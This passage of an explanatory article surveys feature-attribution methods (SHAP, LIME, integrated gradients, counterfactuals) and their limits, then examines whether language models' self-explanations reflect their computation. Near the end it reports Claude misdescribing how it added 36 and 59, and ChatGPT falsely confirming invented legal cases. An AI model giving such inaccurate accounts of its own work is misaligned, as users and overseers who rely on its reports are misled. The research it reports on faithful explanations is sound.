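No single change would get the refused applicant the loan, so the answer is to change both features. A related but less common type of explanation is the semi-factual, or "even if" explanation. In this case, it is that the lender would have refused the loan even if the debt had been low. The lender left this out of the letter advising the applicant to reduce the debt.

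The choice of distance function d can greatly change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance test score. They searched for the smallest change to each student's data that would give that student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance and race restricted to its two recorded values, the search gave one student a grade average of −1.6. Grade averages span only a few points and test scores span dozens, so even a negative grade average counted as nearby. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by dividing each change by a measure of how much the feature typically varies. The search then left the student's grade average at 3.7 and changed only the test score, from 48 to 32.4.

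For the Black students in the example, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. The absence of such a change would not have shown that the predictions were independent of race because, as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual includes only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

The smallest change can also be very hard to find. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects proofs that the problem is computationally hard for ensembles such as random forests and for most single models, with decision trees among the exceptions. Most available tools therefore use heuristics, which look for a change that works but generally can't guarantee that no smaller one exists.

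### Five answers for one applicant

| Method | Question it answers | Answer for the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the output change if one feature changes slightly? | 0 for both features |
| LIME with σ = 0.5 | Which weighted sum best imitates the model close to this application? | About 0.02 for changing either feature |
| SHAP | What is each feature's share of the gap between the average output and this one? | −1/8 each |
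| Integrated gradients from an approved applicant | How much of the gap builds up through each feature on a straight path between the two? | −1/2 each |
| Counterfactual explanation | What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Change both features |

All five answers are correct, but a reader can misread one as the answer to a different question, for instance by taking the zeros to mean that income and debt didn't matter. The applicant who wants to know what to do next needs the last row. A correct answer may also give little information about the rest of the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves limits of this kind for several popular methods.

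### Choosing a baseline

Every attribution compares the input with something, and the choice of comparison can change the scores greatly. SHAP gives the refused applicant −1/8 for each feature because it compares the applicant with all applicants. If the comparison is with an approved applicant, the same formula gives −1/2 for each. If it is with Ben, whom the lender also refused, both scores are 0 because there is no difference in outcome to divide between the features. A lender could choose whichever comparison suited it and still report the scores accurately.

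Sarpong and Commey list several common baselines, including all zeros, the average input, random examples from the training data and, for images, a blurred copy. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. For image networks they use a black image, though they acknowledge that random noise would also qualify. With a black baseline, the formula always gives black pixels a score of 0 because they have the same value as the baseline, even if the network recognises an object by its black parts.

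A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The usual baseline for text sets all of these numbers to zero, which doesn't correspond to any word.

### Filling in the missing features

SHAP needs the model's average output when some features are unknown, but most models can't run with missing inputs, so the missing values have to be filled in. There are two main ways to do this. Interventional SHAP draws values from the marginal distribution, so it fills in a missing debt with debts from all applicants. Observational SHAP draws from the conditional distribution, so it uses debts only from applicants who share the known features, such as a low income.

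In the loan example the choice makes no difference, because the four combinations are equally common and so income and debt are unrelated. In real data they are usually related. Suppose half of all applicants have high income and low debt, the other half have low income and high debt, and a new model uses only income. For a refused applicant, interventional SHAP gives income −1/2 and debt 0. Observational SHAP gives −1/4 to each. Debt gets a share even though the model never uses it, because an applicant's income can be worked out from their debt.

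Chen, Janizek and colleagues found this in health records of about 25,000 people (*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, 2020). They trained a linear model to predict death within five years without giving it body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation, observational SHAP still assigned it importance. They suggest this could help detect a model that relies on a forbidden feature through stand-ins. But it would mislead an auditor who took a non-zero score as proof that the feature is one of the model's inputs.

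*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that estimating the conditional distribution can cause a worse problem. If nobody else in the data has exactly this applicant's income or exactly this applicant's debt, revealing either feature narrows the data down to one person. Whichever feature comes first is credited with the whole gap, so all the features end up with equal scores, whatever the model does. This happened when Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise to data on diabetes patients.

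The interventional version avoids both problems, but it runs the model on combinations that may not exist, such as a high income with high debt in the example above. The training data included no such people, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between observational and interventional SHAP depends on whether one wants to explain the world or the model. For the world, they simulated patients' responses to a drug that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and observational SHAP found more of the 40 than interventional SHAP did. For the model, they used data from LendingClub, an American lending platform, and changed each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average value. Choosing the features by their interventional scores reduced the predicted risk of default much more than choosing them by their observational scores. This is limited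 evidence for interventional SHAP, because the model was a logistic regression, for which the interventional score is by definition the effect of setting a feature to its average. Even without the experiment, there is a good case for using interventional SHAP to explain a refused loan, because the applicant is asking about the lender's model, and a feature that the model ignores shouldn't appear in the answer.

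Users often can't tell whether their SHAP values use the conditional or the marginal distribution. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional distribution, but to compute it they assumed that features were independent, which amounts to using the marginal one. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and adds that the distribution it requires is usually unknown and must be estimated.

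### What the axioms guarantee

Researchers often defend attribution methods by proving that they satisfy certain axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues did this because they could not find an experiment that distinguished an attribution method's errors from the model's. For example, if an explanation of an image classifier highlights the background, either the method is wrong or the classifier uses the background.

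Completeness is the formal name for the adding-up property:

φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

For interventional and observational SHAP, the average output replaces f(x′). The axiom makes the size of a score meaningful, but it doesn't determine how the total is split among the features. For the refused applicant, scores of −1/4 for income and 0 for debt would also be complete.

Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum a·f₁ + b·f₂ of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. For example, if a lender averages two models, and income scores −0.2 in one and −0.4 in the other, income must score −0.3 in the averaged model.

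For a fixed value function, the Shapley value is the only way to score features that satisfies four axioms: completeness, linearity, equal scores for features that play identical roles, and a score of 0 for any feature that never changes the value. People often cite this uniqueness as a reason to trust SHAP. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the theorem doesn't determine which value function to use, and that different choices give very different scores.

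Integrated gradients also has a uniqueness theorem. It is the only method that follows a single path and treats identical features equally. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree even with the same baseline. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the first feature a score of 1 and the second 0, because the first is smaller all along the path. The Shapley value gives each 1/2, because the output stays at 0 until both have increased. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these results is somewhat subjective.

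Implementation invariance is the axiom that gives all three loan programs the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it by noting that training can produce different sets of weights that compute the same function, and they think it undesirable for the explanation to depend on which set results.

Integrated gradients therefore can't, by design, show a network's internal steps, even with more computing power or a better baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues say that they have not addressed the logic employed by the network. Two other methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass scores backwards through the layers. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that both violate the axiom. But their scores can also vary with unimportant details of the network, so they aren't a reliable guide to its steps.

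### Attribution for language models

Attribution is difficult for language models because their output is text, their input can be thousands of words long, and every run costs money. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) adapted LIME and SHAP to these conditions in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. Their system, MExGen, scores each part of a document by how much it influenced the model's summary of the document or its answer to a question about it.

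MExGen first turns the model's output into a number it can explain. If the model provides its probabilities, MExGen uses the average log probability of the words in the original answer. If the model returns only text, as many commercial models do, MExGen deletes part of the document, collects the new answer and measures its similarity to the original. In one example, a model reads a short biography of Beyoncé and answers that she was born and raised in Houston. When the sentence that mentions Houston is removed, the model replies that the answer isn't in the text, and the similarity drops to 0.01.

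To save runs, MExGen scores whole sentences first and then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. Its version of LIME also deletes at most two or three parts at a time and makes about 5 to 10 runs per part, whereas ordinary LIME makes thousands regardless of the text's length. For a document in 60 parts, explaining one answer would still take 300 to 600 runs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate that their experiments took around 1,000 hours of computing.

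The option that takes the least computation is to delete one part at a time, which needs only one run per part. It can miss parts that matter, as the gradient did for the refused applicant. If a document states a fact twice, deleting either statement may leave the answer unchanged, so both get a score of 0. Deleting the two together can reveal that they mattered.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the scores by removing the top-ranked parts, up to 20% of the text, and measuring how much the output changed. MExGen beat the SHAP software library's method for text in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. It also did better than asking the model to rank the parts, though the margin varied a lot. With Granite-3.3, a small IBM model, MExGen scored 18.9 on one set of news articles, against 9.5 for the model's own ranking. With the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on another set, its best version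 scored 14.1 against 13.5. The test somewhat favours MExGen, which also deletes text to compute its scores. Newer, more capable models might now rank the parts as well as MExGen does.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed explanations to 88 machine learning practitioners. 57% thought the version based on text similarity better explained how the model had produced its summary, and 35% chose the version based on the model's own probabilities. The researchers still recommend using the probabilities whenever they are available, because they performed most reliably across the automated tests. They caution that the survey measured people's perceptions, which may differ from how faithful the explanations were.

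## When attributions mislead

People tend to read attributions as forecasts. If a low income has a score of −0.3, they expect a higher income to help, and if a feature has a score of 0, they expect that changing it would make no difference. Researchers do this too. Liu and colleagues (2021) used Shapley values to study eligibility criteria for cancer trials, and took values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the survival results. Such forecasts can fail. In the loan example, income scores −1/8 for the refused applicant, yet a higher income alone would not get the loan. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem is general.

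### Why the scores are poor forecasts

Imagine somebody who wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly, and who has only the attributions to go on. The theorem states that no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee better results than guessing. It has four premises:

1. The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output.
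2. The method is linear. Here this means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.
3. The feature can take any value in some range around its present one, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range that the question is about.
4. The class of possible models is rich enough. It must include models that behave in any chosen way inside that range and continue in straight-line pieces outside it.

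SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the first two premises. The third usually holds, since the baseline is typically a black image, a row of zeros or the whole training set. The fourth holds for neural networks of reasonable size. The theorem does not cover the high-or-low features of the loan example, though Bilodeau and colleagues say the same proof would work for features with more than a few distinct values.

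The proof is easiest to follow with a single feature. In this example, three models each turn a credit score into a probability of approval. The applicant's score is 600, and the baseline applicant's is 300.

| Model | Output at 300 | Output at 550 | Output at 600 | Output at 650 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | +0.20 |
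| C | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.20 |

With one feature, completeness alone requires the attribution to equal the output at 600 minus the output at 300. Models A and B therefore have the same attribution, but a slightly higher credit score helps the applicant under A and hurts them under B. Models A and C treat everyone with a score near 600 identically, yet their attributions have opposite signs. With more features, we can let all three models ignore the extra ones, and linearity then requires the credit score to have the same attributions as before.

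Any rule for reading attributions must treat A and B alike. If it answers "rises" with probability p, it is right about A with probability p and right about B with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, which is also what a coin toss achieves. In the language of statistical tests, the theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where each term is the rule's success rate on the model it handles worst, among the rising models for specificity and the falling models for sensitivity.

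The theorem shows that, for any difference in local behaviour one wants to detect, there are models that differ in exactly that way and have the same attribution. This is stronger than the unsurprising result that a short list of scores fails to distinguish some pair of models.

### Does this happen with real networks?

The theorem concerns guarantees over every model in the class, including models like B that training might never produce. Attributions could be more reliable on real networks.

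Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is common. The first is a calculation for simple models of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline values average zero and are spread widely enough, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope in at least a quarter of cases.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables, including one of credit approvals, and three were collections of small images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded each network's output. From this they determined whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They then checked how well the attributions predicted both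 results.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input) sometimes did much better than guessing and sometimes no better. On images, every method was near chance. The image results probably matter less, since each feature was a single pixel and few people want to know what one pixel does. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simpler, which would explain why the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad worked better on them.

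SHAP scores are easier to interpret when the model is simple. If it is linear, one can calculate its coefficients exactly from the scores. Even then, the sign of a score alone can mislead. If raising a feature's value lowers the output, the feature still gets a positive score when its value is below average.

For small enough changes to a feature, the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to that feature. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear methods can fail even at this task. The scores from these methods depend on the distant baseline, however small the change.

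They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model. For example, to find out whether a model uses a watermark on an X-ray, an engineer can try many values for the watermark's pixels and see whether the output changes. This test never gives a false positive, and each additional run makes it less likely to miss a real effect. For ten pixels, about 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting that a 5% change in their values can move the output by more than 1%.

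Direct testing is guaranteed to be reliable only with a known limit on how sharply the model's output can change, and the number of runs it needs grows exponentially with the number of features. SHAP and integrated gradients don't gain the same guarantee from such a limit, because the impossibility theorem still applies to them.

### What an explanation rules out

The theorem covers only methods that are both complete and linear, so it doesn't apply to the plain gradient or to counterfactual explanations. Günther and colleagues cover a wider range of methods by asking what someone can learn from an explanation beyond what they already know from the decision.

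They start with a set F of models that the lender might be using, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. The decision about an applicant rules out every model that would have given a different output. The explanation then rules out every model that would have had a different explanation. Call the models that survive the first step F_predict and those that survive both steps F_explain. The explanation is informative if

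R(F_explain) < R(F_predict)

Here R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how freely the models in a set can behave. To calculate it, pick n random inputs x₁ to xₙ, give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the model in the set whose outputs match the labels best. The average quality of that best match is

R(F) = E[ max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

If R stays the same, the explanation has done nothing to limit how the lender's model might treat other applicants.

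An explanation can rule out some models and still be uninformative. A decision tree's output is constant within each region, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere. A gradient of 0 rules out only the trees with a boundary exactly at this applicant, and the remaining trees can still fit random labels as well as the full set could. For a linear model, however, the gradient and the output together determine the whole model.

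The results for other methods follow the same pattern. An anchor, for example, is a rule such as "income below 20,000 and debt above 5,000", reported with the share of people meeting the rule who get the same decision.

| Method | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function whose slope is limited and changes at a limited rate |
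| Counterfactual explanation | Any differentiable function | A function whose output changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |

The result for SHAP is the most surprising, because SHAP averages over the whole dataset. But an applicant's scores depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put any number of other people in regions small enough to contain none of those inputs. It can then assign these people any outputs without changing the applicant's scores.

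This happens even with additive models, which are sums of separate functions of each feature and are often considered SHAP's best case. SHAP recovers each function's value for this applicant exactly, apart from a constant. But if the functions can be arbitrarily deep trees, their values at one point can't be used to infer their values anywhere else.

Günther and colleagues conclude that explaining arbitrarily complex models one decision at a time is doomed to fail. This follows if the model could be any function in a set as large as "all differentiable functions", but nobody has to assume so little about a real network. It has a fixed size, and its developer could publish a limit on how sharply its outputs change. But people who receive explanations usually aren't told this limit, and they can't work it out from the explanation.

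An uninformative explanation can still be useful. The counterfactual for the refused applicant correctly shows that the lender would approve somebody with high income and low debt. It is uninformative in the technical sense because knowing the output for one more input barely narrows down the outputs for other inputs. Knowing that one output may be enough for an applicant who can match the counterfactual exactly, but most people can't.

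### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old loan applicant who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her the loan and suggests increasing her balance to $14,000. She plans to earn a little more and save $5,000 a year for two years.

Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also work, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and has a higher income. A counterfactual guarantees neither, because it describes only one case that the model would approve, and a complex model may refuse similar cases all around it.

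An explanation card adds the missing information. In one example, a decision tree trained on German credit data refuses an applicant with no savings, and the advice is to save 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that the advice also holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, that housing makes no difference, and that a change in job or number of dependants might change the decision. It also describes which similar applicants would get the same advice.

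A counterfactual provably becomes informative once it comes with a region around it in which the model always approves. Knowing only that more savings would also lead to approval isn't enough. The region can be tiny, so the card has to give its size.

The researchers could find this region easily because the model was a decision tree, in which each leaf covers a box with known edges. A card is also less necessary for a tree than for most models, since the lender could show the applicant the relevant branch. Finding and guaranteeing such a region in a large neural network is much harder.

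The card for SHAP is for a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a score of −0.22 for age, while a typical 53-year-old has a score of about 0, so the doctor might infer that the predicted risk would be higher if the patient were older. In one of the paper's examples, SHAP scores for age rise from younger to older patients. But when the researchers increase one patient's age and keep everything else fixed, the predicted risk falls. This is possible because the scores for other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age.

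The SHAP card therefore plots the scores of 50 similar patients and adds two lines showing the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when age varies. The doctor can read the scores as forecasts only if the lines are close together, which means the model is nearly additive in this region. The lines come from running the model on altered patient data, so the card partly relies on the kind of direct testing that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

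The researchers haven't yet tested whether the cards prevent misreadings, and they admit the SHAP version is rather technical. The cards also have to come from the provider, who knows the model but may not want to reveal its faults. A model's owner can make its explanations look harmless. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how many queries outsiders would need to check them.

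### When methods disagree

Someone who doesn't know which attribution method to trust might try several and compare the results. The results often disagree, which Krishna and colleagues called the disagreement problem in 2022.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, as they did about the refused applicant. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) that eight methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP, the gradient and integrated gradients, all approximate the model near an input. They differ in which inputs they count as near and how they measure the approximation's error. The paper also proves that every such method has some neighbourhood in which its approximation fails to match the model.

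Agreement between attribution methods doesn't prove that they are accurate, because they can share a fault. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) reports that SHAP and LIME can both fail to detect locally important features, even when the calculations are exact and the features are independent.

A better test compares each method's attributions with a known right answer. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026), who works at the credit company Credit Karma, tested a new gradient-based method against four established ones on artificial data. Only five or six of the 20 features affected the outcome, and the rest were noise. For each method, the table gives the correlation between its ranking of the features and the true ranking, where 1 is perfect, and the share of its total attribution that went to noise features.

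| Method | Ranking, linear data | Noise share, linear data | Ranking, data with interactions | Noise share, data with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katakam's method | 0.71 | 7% | 0.53 | 40% |
| LIME | 0.70 | 17% | 0.23 | 63% |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 16% | 0.47 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 25% | 0.43 | 53% |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 30% | 0.43 | 54% |

LIME was almost the best method on linear data but clearly the worst when features interacted, as expected, since it fits a weighted sum. On the interaction data, every method gave at least 40% of its attribution to features unrelated to the outcome.

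Some of that attribution to noise features may have been correct. Katakam derived the right answers from the formula that generated the data, while the methods were explaining a network trained on it. The networks fitted their training examples perfectly, including the random errors in the labels, but were right on only 84% of new examples from the interaction data. A network that has memorised random errors may be using noise features. Katakam also calculated the right answers by multiplying gradients by inputs, which could favour methods that work similarly.

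Two real datasets, one of incomes and one of credit card defaults, had no correct explanations to compare with, so Katakam replaced the features that each method ranked highest with their averages, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy fell. The five methods scored within about 2.5% of each other. This test uses rankings averaged over many people, so the methods could score alike and still give the same applicant quite different explanations.

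### Suppressor variables

An attribution can also describe the model accurately and still mislead people about the world. In the simplest case, one feature is signal plus noise and another is the noise alone.

Suppose a model estimates a person's weight from the weight of their coat and a scale reading taken with the coat on. The best model subtracts the coat's weight from the reading. Say the average person weighs 70 kg, the average coat weighs 2 kg, and the two weights are unrelated. Someone who weighs 71 kg and wears a 5 kg coat produces a reading of 76 kg. The reading is 4 kg above average, so its SHAP score is +4. The coat is 3 kg above average and the model subtracts it, so its score is −3. The two scores add up to +1, because this person is 1 kg heavier than average.

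The coat is a suppressor variable. Its score is three times as large as the difference the scores explain, even though knowing only a person's coat would not help you guess their weight. The score correctly describes how the model uses the coat, but it does not mean that heavy coats make people lighter or that the model has learned a bias about people who wear them.

The mistake is easier to make when the features are less familiar. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a blood glucose test for diabetes taken by patients who ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. In its simplified formula, glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some random variation. A reading of 125 fits both a diabetic patient who ate nothing and a healthy patient who ate 100 grams. For a given glucose reading, eating more carbohydrate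 therefore makes diabetes less likely, and ordinary Shapley values make a big breakfast look as if it protects against the disease.

Martin and Haufe's remedy, the cc-Shapley value, changes how the calculation treats the other features. It measures how carbohydrate would relate to diabetes if somebody set every patient's glucose to 125, rather than how the two relate among patients whose glucose happens to be 125. Setting the glucose value breaks its link to what the patient ate, so carbohydrate no longer provides any evidence about diabetes and its score becomes 0.

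This assumes that no important common cause is missing, and it requires knowing which variables cause which. Data alone generally can't provide that knowledge. The score of 0 is also an answer to the world question, while a patient may ask what affected the model's prediction. That patient should hear about carbohydrate, because a diagnostic model should use it to correct the glucose reading.

Many scientists use attributions in the hope that an accurate model will reveal how something in the world works. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation are not enough to justify conclusions about the world. Attributions can suggest hypotheses, which then need support from outside the model.

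### Features that stand out

Engineers often use attributions to check whether a model has learned a shortcut. In a well-known 2019 case, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a classifier of horses and cars, and the method highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared more often with one of the two classes. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such a highlight shows that a model has learned to rely on the watermark.

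Researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third it didn't appear at all. The networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. On a standard accuracy measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 on similar pictures but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

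Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, to test pictures with and without the watermark. The watermark stood out for all the networks, including those that had never seen one in training. If attributions revealed what a network had learned, it should have stood out mainly for the networks that had learned the shortcut. Whether the picture contained a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the methods gave that area, while how the network had been trained explained at most 3%. The attribution maps also looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

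Some of this importance may be genuine, because the networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half of the test pictures had one (0.87 instead of 0.90). But an engineer looking at the maps could not have told which networks had learned the shortcut. To find out, the engineer could run each network on the same cat pictures with and without the watermark and count how often adding it changes the answer to "dog".

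## Narrative explanations and how they are made

A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text. It uses all the tokens (words or pieces of words) so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one and repeats. When asked why a bank refused a loan, it produces reasons this way, without checking them against the computation behind the decision.

The reasons may still be correct. How much one can expect of them depends on how the text relates to the decision.

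A chain of thought comes before a model's answer and may be one of its causes. A self-explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it, and is at best an accurate report of how the model reached it. A narrative that a language model writes from another model's SHAP scores inherits any errors in the scores and may add new ones.

### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar argues that self-explanations are not really explanations. The argument has three premises:

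1. An explanation is an output like any other, because the model predicts it one token at a time.
2. A real explanation of an output has to draw on facts about how the model produced it, such as the training data, weights or activations involved.
3. The model has no access to these facts while it writes the explanation.

If all three are true, the text has only the form of a justification. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe. He thinks it makes no difference whether the user asks for the answer and the explanation together or separately.

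A language model does write its explanations by predicting tokens, and people who forget this can end up trusting false answers. In 2023, New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and available in legal databases. But token prediction doesn't imply that explanations are ungrounded. A model also names the capital of France by predicting tokens, and it is usually right. Every token depends on the model's activations, so an explanation could in principle depend on the same activations as the answer.

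The second premise is about grounding, which is different from accuracy. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer-based language model simply because it was trained to. The description is accurate, but it is grounded only if it would change when the internal fact changed. Sarkar accepts that an exoplanation may happen to be correct, but a reader couldn't distinguish it from an incorrect one. His examples of properly grounded explanations include LIME and SHAP, although both work from a model's outputs and can't show which steps produced them.

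The third premise is the weakest, and Sarkar introduces it with an "if". Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that keeps a cache of numbers computed from its activations at each earlier token. The model uses this cache to choose every new token, so when it explains an answer in the same conversation, it can still draw on numbers from the computation of that answer. The cache isn't a readable log and doesn't contain the weights or the training data, but because of it, we can't simply assume that the model lacks access to that computation.

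### Evidence on access

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can use this cache to report on its earlier activations. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an openly available model, a short conversation. While the model processed the first exchange, they added a pattern representing a concept, such as death or music, to its middle layers. They then removed the pattern and asked the model whether somebody had injected a concept. The conversation's wording was the same with and without the injection, so only the cache carried information about it.

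When the researchers simply asked the model, the probability of a "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. When they added a document explaining how information from earlier activations could reach later answers, these figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. They also read off the model's likely answer at each layer. A few layers before the end, the probability of "yes" after an injection was close to 100%, but the final layers suppressed it. So the model's "no" was poor evidence that the information was missing.

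However, the injections also changed the answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, so part of the effect may be a general disturbance of uncertain answers. In a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, adding the same document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

One of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing how a model explains an answer. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model called the word an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. The second account was also false, because Lindsey had written the word both times,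 so access to earlier activations doesn't guarantee a true explanation.

In another test, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named an injected concept only about 20% of the time, and Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. Even when they succeeded, the models added details about their supposed experience that they may have made up.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence as mixed. It cites a 2025 study in which Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports a similar result for sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens. Models guessed their own temperature no better than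 that of other models.

Some models trained to describe activations describe their own better than those of other models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes this advantage to architecture, since a model already computes with its own internal representations, and argues that it isn't evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. Whatever we call the ability, Sarkar's premise depends on whether information about how an answer arose can affect the explanation. The injection experiments show that information from earlier activations sometimes reaches later reports.

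So the third premise is not true of all self-explanations, but it could still be true of most. Detecting an injected concept is much easier than giving the reasons for a diagnosis, and no model in either set of experiments correctly reported the steps behind an ordinary answer.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which traced the path from Dallas to Austin, also describes a case in which a model's explanation was wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. The attribution graph showed two parallel paths.

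One path estimated the size of the sum. Units for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated units for a sum near 92. The other worked out the last digit. Units that respond to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 activated units for a sum ending in 5. Combining "near 92" with "ends in 5" gives 95.

The units for the last digit work like an entry in a memorised addition table, and Claude also uses them outside arithmetic. In one list of scientific references, they helped it predict that a journal volume was published in 1995. When the researchers replaced the units for 6 and 9 with those for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the units were doing the addition.

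The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But the graph for this conversation contained the same parallel paths. The explanation is partly right, because one path deals with the last digits separately. It leaves out the estimate, though, and describes a carrying step that isn't in the graph.

The likely reason is that Claude learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its weights until it predicted sums correctly, which produced the parallel paths. It learned to write explanations by imitating people, and people explain addition by carrying the one. Human writing contains many arithmetic lessons but no descriptions of units for sums near 92. A model that learns to explain from such text will tend to describe how a person would do the task.

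Claude's explanation is a good lesson in addition. Both methods give 95, so a reader who checks the arithmetic will find nothing wrong. The case is what we would expect if Sarkar's argument is right, but it doesn't prove that Claude lacked access to its earlier activations. Claude may have had some access but never learned in training to use it.

People also misreport their reasons. In experiments described by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons that demonstrably had not caused their choices. Barez and colleagues still think it is fair to hold language models to a higher standard. In critical fields, what people say can be checked against other evidence, such as official documents, and researchers can inspect a model's activations in a way that nobody may inspect a person's thoughts.

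### Reading a chain of thought as the computation

There is a better case for treating a chain of thought as an account of the computation. A transformer can do only a limited number of steps for each token, so to solve a hard problem it may have to write down intermediate results and use them later. Barez and colleagues acknowledge the view that the text is part of the computation in difficult tasks.

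A chain of thought can also improve answers even when its words don't describe the calculation, because the additional tokens let the network do more computation before answering. In some experiments, models solved more problems when they could produce meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before answering. In others, models trained on corrupted reasoning steps could perform about as well as those trained on correct ones.

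Researchers often rely on chains of thought anyway, as the count of 1,000 papers by Barez and colleagues indicated. The language model GPT-4o sorted the papers into five levels, according to which of their claims would fail if chains of thought did not reflect the model's computation. In 217 papers, part of the method or an argument would fail. For 186 of these it was part of the method, such as diagnosing a model's errors by reading its reasoning, and for 31 it was an argument about safety or deployment. Another 152 presented the reasoning to readers as an explanation but based nothing else on it.

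The share was similar for papers on autonomous robots (14 of 37) and medical papers (14 of 35), but lower for papers on law and finance (3 of 13).

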